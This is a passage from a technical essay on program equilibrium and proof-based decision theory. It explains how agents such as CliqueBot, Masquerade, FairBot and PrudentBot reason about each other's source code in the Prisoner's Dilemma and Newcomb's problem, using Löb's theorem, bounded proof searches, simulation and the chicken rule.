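To find the payoff for a, X changes line 1 to "x = a". The condition in line 2 holds, and the modified program returns 1. If line 1 is "x = b", the program skips line 2 and returns 10 in line 3. X doesn't have to run itself, because the modified programs no longer call it.

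Here is one way to write the Prisoner's Dilemma, leaving out the inputs that G passes to the players:

```
1  x = X()
2  y = Y()
3  U = 0
4  if y == C: U = U + 10
5  if x == D: U = U + 1
6  V = 0
7  if x == C: V = V + 10
8  if y == D: V = V + 1
9  return U, V
```

The payoff matrix doesn't appear in this code. Each player gets 10 if the other cooperates and 1 for defecting. To find the cell where both defect, X changes the first two lines to "x = D" and "y = D". Lines 4 and 7 then add nothing, line 5 raises U to 1 and line 8 raises V to 1, so the program returns (1, 1). The same steps give (10, 10) for C and C, (0, 11) for C and D, and (11, 0) for D and C. If X has n possible outputs and Y has m, filling in the whole matrix takes nm runs.

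X can now reject the wrong matrix that listed −5 for mutual defection, because the statement "with D in place of both calls, the game code returns −5 for X" is false whatever X does. X couldn't refute the corresponding conditional.

The modified program, G(D, D), is a finite computation, so PA can prove that it returns 1, 1, and if PA is consistent, it can't prove that G(D, D) returns anything else. If X's module has also proved that X outputs C, then every conditional beginning "if X outputs D" is provable. But X's real output doesn't affect the result of G(D, D), because G(D, D) contains no call to X. A comment under LaVictoire's post compares this to a calculator. The question "What is 2 + 3?" has one right answer, while any answer to "What does this calculator output for 2 + 3?" is self-consistent, including 42.

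The table also agrees with the round the programs actually play. If X outputs x and Y outputs y, the two calls in G return the constants that X substituted for them.

LaVictoire admits that the first part assumed X had the correct payoff matrix, which it needs to find a Nash equilibrium. X can work out both players' payoffs by substitution if its inference module can follow the game code to the end.

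### The causal decision theory program

As LaVictoire had hinted in the comments on *Decision Theories*, this leads to causal decision theory. His program for it works as follows:

1. For every pair of outputs, find U(x, y) and V(x, y) by substitution.
2. Try to deduce Y's output. If this succeeds, output the x with the largest U(x, y) for that y.
3. Otherwise, output a Nash equilibrium strategy.

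If Y randomises and X can deduce the probabilities, X compares expected payoffs. A mixed equilibrium counts as one more option for each player, with the expected payoffs in its row and column.

The agent with a given matrix had to prove a separate reply to each of its own possible outputs, and its conclusions about the outputs it didn't choose could be spurious. The causal program, X, proves a single unconditional statement, "Y outputs y", which is true if its module is valid. It then compares all its options against that y. Y may still base its output on X's code, but this circularity can't distort the comparison, because the entries in column y don't depend on what X outputs. LaVictoire describes X as treating Y's reasoning about X as if it were about an unrelated program. X therefore acts as though its output couldn't affect Y's, which makes the program a version of causal decision theory.

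Reading the matrix by substitution avoids several of the earlier failures. In the one-player game, X compares 1 with 10 and outputs b, whatever else its module has proved. "X outputs a" is therefore false, so a valid module can't prove it. Against a program that always throws Rock, X deduces that its opponent will throw Rock, finds payoffs of 0 for Rock, 1 for Paper and −1 for Scissors, and throws Paper. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the "nuclear holocaust" option, X deduces that an unconditional defector outputs D, finds payoffs of 0, 1 and −1 for its own options, and defects.

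LaVictoire says the program acts optimally in zero-sum games and in games that effectively have one player, where Y's output doesn't depend on X's code and X can deduce that output. The zero-sum claim needs a qualification, because X doesn't exploit a bias in Y that it can't prove. If X deduces Y's output, it gets as much as any program could against that output. Otherwise, it plays an equilibrium strategy, which secures the value of the game (0 in Rock, Paper, Scissors).

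Self-fulfilling proofs can still affect the result. Suppose the program plays a copy of itself in a game that pays both players 2 if they both output A, 1 if they both output B, and 0 otherwise. Each program uses a halting oracle to check whether PA proves that the other outputs B before it checks for A. If PA proves that both output B, each program finds the proof about the other and replies with B. So if "both output B" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. Both programs get 1, though they would have got 2 if they had checked for A first. Since the other program does output B, replying with A would pay 0, so the reasoning is not spurious.

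### How far the program resists exploitation

LaVictoire also claims that nobody can exploit the program, meaning that if the Nash equilibrium that is worst for X gives u to X and v to Y, then either X gets at least u or Y gets at most v. An opponent that tries to maximise its own payoff should therefore leave X with at least u.

This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium and X always gets at least 1. It isn't true of every game, as this one shows (X's payoff comes first in each cell):

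| | Y outputs left | Y outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| X outputs up | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| X outputs down | 0, 7 | 1, 6 |

Left is dominant for Y, and X's best reply to it is up, so the only equilibrium gives both players 5. But suppose Y's entire code is "output right". X deduces this and outputs down, because down gives it 1 and up gives it 0. X then gets 1 and Y gets 6, instead of 5 each. So a programmer who expects to face X gains by submitting a program that plays a dominated strategy. The same effect occurs in a duopoly, where a firm that can commit to a large output before its rival decides may earn more than in the Cournot equilibrium.

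LaVictoire mentions a variant that avoids this. X plays its best reply to the output it has deduced only if that reply gives it more than its default equilibrium payoff. Otherwise X plays its default strategy, and Y gets no more than its own payoff in the default equilibrium, by the definition of an equilibrium.

This protection makes the variant output up against "output right", so it gets 0 instead of 1. That makes sense if the refusal discourages programmers from submitting such opponents, but it only lowers the variant's payoff if the opponent was going to output right anyway. LaVictoire recognised this trade-off and thought that other algorithms could often avoid it.

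### Two boxes, and defection against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the causal program X always defects. D has the larger entry whatever output X deduces for Y, and if X deduces nothing, D is still the only equilibrium. When X plays a copy of itself, both defect and each gets 1. In Newcomb's problem, X takes both boxes for the same reason. P can't validly deduce that X takes one box, so it leaves the opaque box empty and X gets 1.

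The agent with a given matrix could also get these payoffs, but only if its search reached misleading conditionals first. The causal program gets them no matter how well its module works. LaVictoire comments that a programmer who expects to face P has every incentive to make it easy to deduce that their program takes one box.

### Cliquish Decision Theory

LaVictoire's first improvement adds a rule that X cooperates if the matrix is a Prisoner's Dilemma and Y's code is identical to X's. X can test the first condition by comparing the entries in the matrix, and the second by comparing its source code with Y's. This rule makes X a CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a causal decision theorist elsewhere.

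| Game | Causal program | With the extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| One player, $1 or $10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that always throws Rock | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that always cooperates | 11 | 11 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy | 1 | 10 |
| Newcomb's problem | 1 | 1 |

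The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that CliqueBots are stable in one respect, because two of them form a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which each programmer chooses what code to submit. If one programmer submits a CliqueBot, the other gets 10 for submitting the same text and at most 1 for anything else. This holds even though mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

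Because an exact match of texts is a narrow condition, LaVictoire extends the rule to programs whose code is different but equivalent. He calls the result Cliquish Decision Theory. The test for equivalence needs care. It might seem enough for X to cooperate whenever it can prove that its output and Y's output are the same in this round, but X would then cooperate with a program that always cooperates:

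1. Suppose it is provable that the two outputs are the same. X finds the proof and cooperates.
2. Y always cooperates, so the outputs are the same.
3. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the outputs are the same, and X cooperates.

X gets 10, while the causal program, which lacks the extra rule, would have defected and got 11. X therefore has to test whether the programs are equivalent, and matching outputs in one round don't show that they are.

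LaVictoire thought the exception was justified but ad hoc. He wanted a program that cooperates with its copy for a general reason, and a programmer can't use a list of patches to work out what to do in a new kind of game, such as one with three players. For example, a commenter described a game in which one player gets 2 and the other loses 1 if both choose their first option, and both get 0 otherwise. The commenter asked whether a program should accept the loss to benefit its copy. LaVictoire answered that a causal decision theorist wouldn't, while a CliqueBot would do whatever its programmer had decided in advance. A programmer could likewise add a rule for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but that rule would also be ad hoc.

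Cliquish Decision Theory also misses opportunities to cooperate. LaVictoire says that several programs improve on the causal one and cooperate with one another, although they don't all cooperate with the same third parties. Suppose A and B are two such programs, and only A cooperates with a third program, Z. If the Cliquish program X were equivalent to A, it would cooperate with B, as A does. But apart from patches, X cooperates only with programs equivalent to itself, so B would have to be equivalent to X and therefore to A, which is impossible because A and B treat Z differently. By the same argument, X isn't equivalent to B either, so it defects against both.

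### Which calls are the agent?

Substitution requires knowing where the agent appears in the code. LaVictoire's organisers provide this information by writing game code that calls X in one place and Y in another. The forum post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* shows that a lot can depend on how such calls are written.

The post describes a causal decision theorist as an agent that can run other programs for a limited number of steps but can't look for proofs that two programs return the same value. In the comments, its author gives a simple version of this agent. The agent goes through the game code and replaces every program that takes too long to run with a variable. One of these variables stands for the agent's own output. The agent assumes some probabilities for the others and picks the output with the highest expected payoff.

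A commenter asked what this agent does in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose code calls the agent twice. The author answered that if both calls use the same name, they share one variable, so even a causal decision theorist cooperates. To get the usual result, the code has to call the copy by another name. Suppose the first two lines of the code above were "x = Self()" and "y = Self()". Substitution would then give 10 for C and 1 for D, so the agent would cooperate. If the second line were "y = Copy()", the same two computations would take place, but the agent would give the copy a fixed probability of cooperating. D would again be worth 1 more than C, so the agent would defect.

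A copy is harder to spot if its code looks different. *Controlling Constant Programs* gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor, agent2(), always returns the same output as agent() but doesn't otherwise resemble it. Here 1 means one box and 2 means both:

```
1  small = 1000
2  if agent2() == 2: big = 0
3  else: big = 1000000
4  if agent() == 2: return big + small
5  else: return big
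```

Suppose the agent replaces only the call to agent() in line 4, so the call in line 2 still runs. If the agent in fact takes both boxes, agent2() returns 2 and the opaque box is empty. The table shows what the agent computes and what it would compute if somebody had marked both calls.

| | Only agent() marked | Both calls marked |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

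With only the one call marked, the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000, the payoff listed in its table. Both numbers in that column are correct results of running the modified code. But the 0 is wrong for this decision, because if the agent's algorithm returned 1, agent2() would return 1 as well.

Which column a programmer should use depends on what they can change. Soares and Fallenstein argue that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who can rewrite an agent after it has been copied but before it acts should make it defect, while someone writing the algorithm that both copies will run should make it cooperate. Similarly, a programmer who could rewrite agent() while agent2() stayed a two-boxer should use the left column, and one whose choice of code determines both outputs should use the right column.

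Nesov also considers a version in which the game takes the agent's action as an explicit input but still calls agent2() for the prediction. He warns that this format tempts one to consider only the labelled input, an error he calls "explicit dependence bias". In his view, an agent should ignore such labels and work out for itself how the result depends on its decision. When a commenter asked why the agent couldn't simply replace its own call with each action and pick the best result, Nesov referred him to the version with agent2().

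Asked a similar question about his own proof-searching agent, Slepnev admitted that it added little to substitution when the calls were easy to identify, except that it would detect a program that provably returned the same value. NDT can do this too, but it detects hidden copies through the same kind of conditionals that can mislead it. Substitution avoids the misleading conditionals because it takes the list of calls as given.

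### Dividing the world

A commenter on the third part of the series objected to this trust. LaVictoire's later programs, like the causal one, require somebody to divide the world beforehand into the agent X, other agents Y and "dumb matter" G. The commenter thought this was misguided because the world doesn't divide cleanly into these parts. In the commenter's view, researchers who take this approach should at least acknowledge the problem of recognising oneself and other agents, and say how it could be solved in principle. Nobody had answered the objection in the thread when a later reader asked about it.

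Soares and Fallenstein describe the same difficulty for causal decision theory in general. A sufficiently accurate model of the world would contain transistors or neurons, and the agent's action would arise from their behaviour rather than being a basic object in the model. One could draw a boundary around some of them, but this becomes hard if, for example, the agent spreads itself over several machines. Substitution gives X the kind of function that Emmy lacks in Demski and Garrabrant's example, but only after someone has decided what counts as its inputs.

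One participant in another forum discussion suggested a strict format to keep the parts separate. A programmer writes the world first, leaving an empty place for the agent's strategy, and the world may not refer to the agent's choices anywhere else. If the world contains copies of the agent, the programmer has to include the rule that produces them. Another participant asked how anyone could enforce this, since somebody could copy the agent's code, rename its symbols, run it inside several layers of emulators and hide the result in a simulated planet. The format works for problems that people write themselves, but the second participant replied that we don't get to choose the real world.

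### Fair problems

LaVictoire's defence is that he claims success only on fair problems, where payoffs depend only on the programs' outputs and each program is a real attempt to maximise its own payoff. This excludes an opponent that "rewards stupidity", for instance by giving X its best result only if X is provably a causal decision theorist.

gRR's game isn't fair either, and it misleads an agent that reads its payoffs by substitution. If the game finds a proof that the agent outputs 1, only action 1 pays (5), and if not, only action 2 pays (10). Suppose the agent has enough time to run this search when it computes its payoffs.

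1. If the search succeeds, substitution gives 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so the agent outputs 1.
2. So if "the agent outputs 1" has a proof within the game's length limit, it is true.
3. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists if the limit is large enough.

The search therefore succeeds and the agent gets 5. A program that only outputs 2 would get 10. The agent read its payoffs correctly, but its code had already determined which payoffs the game offered.

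Soares and Fallenstein's example of an agent that might overheat is also unfair by this standard. Some choices take more computation than others, so the result depends partly on how the agent reaches its output. A table of outputs can't represent that, even though real machines do overheat.

Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem is harder to exclude. If agent2() always matches whichever agent is playing, the payoff depends only on the agent's output (1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both), so the problem is fair. But substitution at the one marked call gives the wrong table, so LaVictoire's defence must also require that the game code contain no unmarked program whose output depends on a player's code or necessarily matches a player's output. His tournament meets this condition by explicitly including predictors and copies as the opponent Y.

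Even then, the causal program gets only 1 against P and against its copy. Both problems are fair, with every call marked and every entry in the matrix correct. X loses because it compares its options against a single fixed output of Y, although Y's output depends on X's code. LaVictoire next considered substituting a simpler program for X's source code in the input that Y receives.

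## Testing the opponent against simpler programs

LaVictoire's next program keeps the payoff matrix but no longer holds Y's output fixed. X deduces how Y would respond to several simple programs in X's place, then imitates the one that does best.

### Constant programs

For each of its possible outputs xᵢ, X considers a constant program Aᵢ, whose entire code is "output xᵢ". The first version takes three steps:

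1. For each Aᵢ, try to deduce what Y outputs when it receives the code of Aᵢ instead of X's code, and look up the payoff uᵢ for xᵢ against that output.
2. If this succeeds for every Aᵢ, output the xᵢ with the largest uᵢ.
3. Otherwise, output a Nash equilibrium strategy.

In Newcomb's problem, P can easily tell that A₁ takes one box and A₂ takes both. X deduces that P would fill the opaque box for A₁ and leave it empty for A₂, which gives payoffs of 100 and 1. X therefore takes one box. If P can follow this reasoning, it fills the box, and X gets 100.

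Spurious counterfactuals don't arise here. "P leaves the box empty when it receives the code of A₁" is a statement about a separate computation. The statement is false whether or not X takes one box, so a valid module can't prove it.

But the program has two faults. The first appears if P can work out what A₁ and A₂ do but not what X does, because X is more complicated. X still takes one box, P leaves it empty, and X gets 0, the worst result in the matrix.

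The second fault appears when X plays a copy of itself, Y, in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Y faced a program that always cooperates, it would find payoffs of 10 for C and 11 for D, so it would defect. If it faced one that always defects, it would find payoffs of 0 for C and 1 for D, and defect again. X deduces that Y would defect in both cases, so it finds payoffs of 0 for imitating the cooperator and 1 for imitating the defector. Both copies therefore defect and get 1.

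### The sanity check

The first fault also lets opponents exploit X. Suppose Y cooperates with the constant cooperator and defects against every other program. X finds payoffs of 10 for C and 1 for D, so it cooperates, and Y defects.

LaVictoire's remedy was a "sanity check". Before X outputs xᵢ, it tries to prove that Y's output against X itself, not against Aᵢ, gives X at least uᵢ. If X can't prove this, it plays its equilibrium strategy. X now takes one box only if it can prove that P will fill that box. Against the weaker P it takes both boxes and gets 1 instead of 0, and against the exploiter it defects and also gets 1.

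The check doesn't help X against its copy, because the best constant program to imitate is still the defector.

### Masquerade

A constant program can't make its cooperation depend on the opponent's, so LaVictoire added programs that can. For every function f from Y's possible outputs to X's, the program A_f tries to deduce what Y outputs against A_f, then applies f to the answer. If X has n possible outputs and Y has m, there are nᵐ such functions, which makes four in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

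| If A_f deduces that Y outputs C | If A_f deduces that Y outputs D | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | always cooperates |
| D | D | always defects |
| C | D | matches Y |
| D | C | does the opposite of Y |

X works out how each of these programs would fare against Y, picks the most successful, runs the sanity check, and outputs whatever that program outputs. LaVictoire compared each function to a deal that X offers Y, though the two exchange no messages. He presented the algorithm as a way to implement Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, and later called it Masquerade because the simple programs act as its masks.

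When two copies of Masquerade play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the matching program should be the best mask. Y should cooperate with it for the same reason that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and no other mask gets more than 10. But each copy cooperates only after it has proved that the other will. One might expect both to wait in vain, but Löb's theorem gives a different result:

1. Suppose that "X and Y both cooperate" is provable.
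2. Then "Y cooperates" is provable, so X passes its sanity check and cooperates. "X cooperates" is also provable, so Y does the same.
3. So if "X and Y both cooperate" is provable, it is true. The formal system can prove this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, "X and Y both cooperate" is provable. Both programs find the proofs they need, and each gets 10.

LaVictoire's original argument began with a proof about Y's output alone. A commenter noticed that this didn't show how Y would prove anything about X. Starting with a proof about both outputs fixes this. Line 2 also requires both searches to run long enough to find the proofs.

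Another commenter thought the result less impressive than LaVictoire did, because the programmers are the real players and each makes a binding commitment by submitting a program that the opponent can read. Game theorists have long known that such commitments can resolve most dilemmas. This is true, but it doesn't tell a programmer which program to submit. The known answer, CliqueBot, cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own.

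### The flaw and the repair

The argument for cooperation takes for granted that X can work out how each mask would fare. LaVictoire later found that it sometimes can't.

The matching program causes the problem. It defects against a constant defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. To deduce that it defects, X has to keep reasoning until that search has run out. But then X's reasoning is too long for the matching program to follow, so the matching program can't deduce that X cooperates, and it defects against X. Giving the matching program a longer search doesn't help, because X then needs a longer one too.

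The problem is worse for some pairs of masks, such as the matching program and the opposite program. If each deduced the other's output correctly, their outputs would have to be both the same and different.

LaVictoire first thought the flaw was fatal, but then repaired the algorithm for the Prisoner's Dilemma with two changes. Masquerade now tries only two masks, the constant defector and a new matching program called FairBot. FairBot searches for proofs in PA, then PA+1, and so on up to a fixed level. At each level it looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, then for a proof that its opponent defects, and it matches whichever move it proves. It can therefore defect as soon as it proves that its opponent defects, without waiting for its whole search to fail.

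The table shows the formal system in which LaVictoire proved each result.

| Result | Formal system |
|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | PA |
| FairBot defects against a constant defector | PA+1 |
| Masquerade defects against a constant defector | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and FairBot cooperate | PA+3 |
| Two Masquerades cooperate | PA+4 |

The second result needs PA+1 because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation first. PA can prove that the constant defector defects, but it can't prove that PA contains no proof that it cooperates, since that would amount to proving PA's own consistency. PA+1 includes PA's consistency as an axiom. The later results need stronger systems for similar reasons.

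A commenter asked how PA+3 could know that FairBot wouldn't find a contrary proof in a weaker system before it found that Masquerade cooperates. Fallenstein supplied the missing argument, which PA+3 can carry out:

1. Suppose PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects.
2. FairBot must have found a proof in PA+2 or a weaker system that Masquerade defects. PA+3 assumes that PA+2 is consistent, so it concludes that Masquerade does defect.
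3. Masquerade would have cooperated if PA+3 proved that FairBot cooperates. So there is something PA+3 doesn't prove, which means that it is consistent.
4. But PA+3 proves both that Masquerade cooperates (line 1) and that it defects (line 2), which is a contradiction.

The repaired program also cooperates only if its best mask earns more than mutual defection. LaVictoire planned to extend the program to any payoff matrix, with a mask for every constant strategy and every deal that both players prefer to some equilibrium. His proof covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

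One commenter proposed a much shorter program. It defects if it finds a short proof that its opponent cooperates. Failing that, it cooperates if it finds a longer proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise it defects. This program exploits an opponent that always cooperates, but it cooperates with a copy of itself. No short proof that the copy cooperates can exist, because finding it would make the copy defect too. A longer proof can establish this and then use Löb's theorem to show that the copy cooperates.

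LaVictoire objected that this short program would cooperate with a constant cooperator that first wasted time on a pointless calculation, when it would have earned more by giving up sooner. The commenter answered with a slow version of FairBot that cooperates with the short program but not with Masquerade, so neither of those two is better against every opponent.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

In 2014, LaVictoire and his co-authors published a simpler approach for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. PrudentBot cooperates if two conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

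- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the constant defector.

The second condition tests the opponent against a simpler program, as Masquerade does. The table gives each program's output and payoff. CooperateBot is the program that always cooperates.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
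|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, 10 | D, 1 | C, 10 | C, 10 |
| PrudentBot | D, 11 | D, 1 | C, 10 | C, 10 |

If PA is sound, neither program ever cooperates with a defector, because each needs a proof that its opponent cooperates.

FairBot's cooperation with its copy follows from its definition. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then it does, so Löb's theorem applies directly. Slepnev proved this first, in an unpublished draft. PrudentBot's case takes a little more work:

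1. PA proves that DefectBot defects against PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA doesn't prove the opposite. PrudentBot's first condition therefore fails against DefectBot, and PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.
3. So when PrudentBot plays its copy, the second condition holds, and PA can check the proof that makes it hold.
4. PA therefore proves that if "PrudentBot cooperates with its copy" is provable in PA, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy.

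If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, line 2 would fail and the copies would defect.

These programs cooperate much more widely than CliqueBot. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different languages and their formal systems contradict each other. One could search for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This works because the Löbian argument needs only PA, and both systems can prove whatever PA proves.

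Barasz and colleagues also show that PrudentBot needs a test like its second condition. They consider "modal agents", whose outputs depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler modal agents. Suppose a modal agent checks only how the opponent behaves towards it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot and misses the extra 1 from defecting.

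No modal agent does best against every opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program if PA can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot gets 1 against TrollBot while CooperateBot gets 10. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

Whether a program should exploit CooperateBot is disputed. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate into a more dangerous form but doesn't. A person with a cold wouldn't repay the virus by infecting friends. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld is less sure. In a February 2026 interview, Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, he explains that a programmer might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates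 only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third tests for cooperation with the second, and so on. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. Oesterheld thinks exploitation makes more sense against objects that nobody designed as players, or opponents whose programmers probably made a mistake.

He also finds PrudentBot's test somewhat artificial, because it checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, when what matters is whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. That question brings back the original difficulty, because it concerns an action that PrudentBot might not take.

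### Helpful and harmful self-fulfilling proofs

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5 because, by Löb's theorem, it can prove a statement that its own choice makes true. That statement is a conditional about taking the $10, and it is true only because the agent doesn't take it. FairBot cooperates with its copy by the same kind of argument, but the statement it acts on, "my opponent cooperates", correctly describes what its opponent does.

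Two programs from Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that material conditionals can be safe or unsafe depending on how a program uses them:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects.
- DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

CIMCIC cooperates when it acts on its proof, which makes the first half of the conditional true, so its opponent really does cooperate. DIMCID instead defects, which makes the first half false, so the conditional doesn't show what would happen if it cooperated. If their proof searches are long enough, two CIMCICs cooperate with each other and two DIMCIDs defect against each other. Each DIMCID has proved "if I cooperate, my copy defects", the same spurious counterfactual that can make an agent with a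 given payoff matrix defect against its copy.

A self-fulfilling proof can also do harm when it isn't spurious. The program CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. If two CUPODs play each other and search long enough for proofs, it follows from Löb's theorem that each proves the other defects, so both defect. Both proofs are correct, but each program gets 1 when both could have had 10. To avoid this, a programmer has to make the program act on proofs of the good outcome.

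### What the programs take as given

The programmer therefore has to know which outcome is good. FairBot and PrudentBot contain no payoffs, only the letters C and D, and Oesterheld points out that renaming the outputs doesn't change the logic. In a game that gives each player a payoff of 1 if both output C and 10 if both output D, two FairBots would still output C, because the Prisoner's Dilemma's ranking of outcomes is built into their code.

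Masquerade reads a payoff matrix, which somebody has to supply or X has to compute by substitution. Substitution requires knowing which calls in the game code are the players. The sanity check doesn't catch errors in the matrix. Suppose the matrix wrongly lists −5 for mutual defection, and Y always defects. In the version with four masks, always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns −5. X chooses to cooperate, then proves that Y's actual output gives it the expected 0. The check succeeds because it tests X's prediction of Y, which is correct.

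A correct matrix may still not determine which deal to choose. LaVictoire's algorithm always chooses the deal it ranks highest among those that Y would accept. If two such programs rank different deals highest, they fail to agree, even if each would have accepted a compromise. Barasz and colleagues' open problems include games with several good outcomes.

### Programs with limited searches

In Barasz and colleagues' analysis, the actions of FairBot and PrudentBot depend on whether a proof of any length exists. Critch and colleagues study programs that check every text of up to k characters for a proof and then stop. Their DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with this limit.

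The limit on proof length, k, can decide the outcome. CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot when k = 10, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters, but it finds a proof and defects when k = 1,000,000,000. For large enough k, a bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two DUPOCs cooperate. When Critch and colleagues described this game to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the programs would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

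Checking texts in alphabetical order takes exponential time. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so a programmer could put the known proof of cooperation first, and two DUPOCs would finish almost at once.

Two DUPOCs, like two CliqueBots, form what game theorists call a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game between programmers. Each programmer gets 10, and could get 11 only if DUPOC cooperated with a defector, which it never does. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same concept in experiments with large language models, where the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

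Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The idealised case, where both programs search all of PA, is easier:

1. CUPOD cooperates only if PA doesn't prove that DUPOC defects. A proof that CUPOD cooperates would therefore show that there is something PA doesn't prove, and so that PA is consistent. PA has no such proof, so DUPOC defects.
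2. DUPOC defects only if PA doesn't prove that CUPOD cooperates. For the same reason, PA can't prove that DUPOC defects, so CUPOD cooperates.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to limited searches, because when a finite search fails, PA can prove this by going through every text. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, report a proof that settles the outcome for the limited programs. They also formalised their results in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step, and state where a result depends on an unresolved question about proof length.

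Critch and colleagues also left open whether a version of PrudentBot with a limited search exists. Another of their open problems adds a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "encroachment", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. They want a program that aims first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches only if both fail. The second search would have to depend on the first one failing, and a similar difficulty broke the original Masquerade.

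### Simulation instead of proof

A program could also run its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would run each other forever. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a simple program that avoids this. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent, with its own code as input, and copies the output. When two of these programs play each other, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another, and every program above it copies that, so both cooperate.

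With ε = 0.05, the program cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. It gets 0.95 on average, slightly less than the 1 that FairBot gets, and DefectBot gets 1.5. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations, which averages about 1/ε runs. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets 10, so an opponent does better by always cooperating than by always defecting.

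Oesterheld's program can also cooperate with proof-based programs. Suppose a program Y cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove because Oesterheld's program either cooperates at once or copies Y, so both programs cooperate.

In a game with three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and new simulations would start faster than old ones stopped. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solve this by passing the same sequence of random numbers to every simulation, so that all the simulations stop at the same point in the sequence. The method works best if the players share a source of random numbers. If each has only its own, one player's simulation of another may differ from what the other player does.

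Neither proof nor simulation determines how the players should divide the gains from cooperation. With programs that compare source code, any outcome that gives both players at least the payoff of mutual defection can be a program equilibrium. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 6 and the second gets 10.4. The first player's programmer accepts this because the second program defects against any other submission.

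All these results assume that a program can read or run its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If the distribution is the same for every opponent, it provides no information about which one the program is facing, and the game reduces to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If it always identifies the opponent with certainty, it provides as much information as reading the code would. In their experiments, more informative distributions increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain. They also increased cooperation under replicator dynamics, a model in which more successful programs become more common over time.

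## The chicken rule: acting against any proof of one's own choice

Masquerade needs a payoff matrix, and PrudentBot's code contains the Prisoner's Dilemma's ranking of outcomes. In 2011, Nesov proposed a fix that needs neither. The agent still proves conditionals about its own output, as NDT does, but it first checks whether its formal system proves that it won't take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately.

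### The rule and its proof

Nesov first stated the rule on the decision theory mailing list. When Slepnev later considered agents with an oracle, Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a neater result for them. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* presents the algorithm, in which X uses an oracle to check what a formal system S, such as PA, can prove.

1. For each action, ask whether S proves that X doesn't take it. If so, take it immediately.
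2. For each action x, find a number u such that S proves "if X outputs x, then U = u". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Output the action with the largest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Slepnev calls it playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

Suppose that S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The rule then guarantees that each action has at most one provable payoff:

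1. Suppose S proves that X doesn't take some action. Step 1 makes X take the first such action it checks, so S has proved a falsehood. A sound system can't do that, so step 1 never fires, and S doesn't rule out any action.
2. Suppose S proves two different payoffs for the same action. Together, the two conditionals imply that X doesn't take the action, so S proves that too. This contradicts line 1.
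3. So if S proves the genuine conditional about an action, it proves no other payoff for that action. X finds the genuine payoff in whatever order it searches.

In the one-player game, S proves from the game code that a pays $1 and b pays $10. These are the only provable payoffs, so X outputs b. The misleading series began with a proof that X outputs a. From this, S would also prove that X doesn't output b, so step 1 would make X output b.

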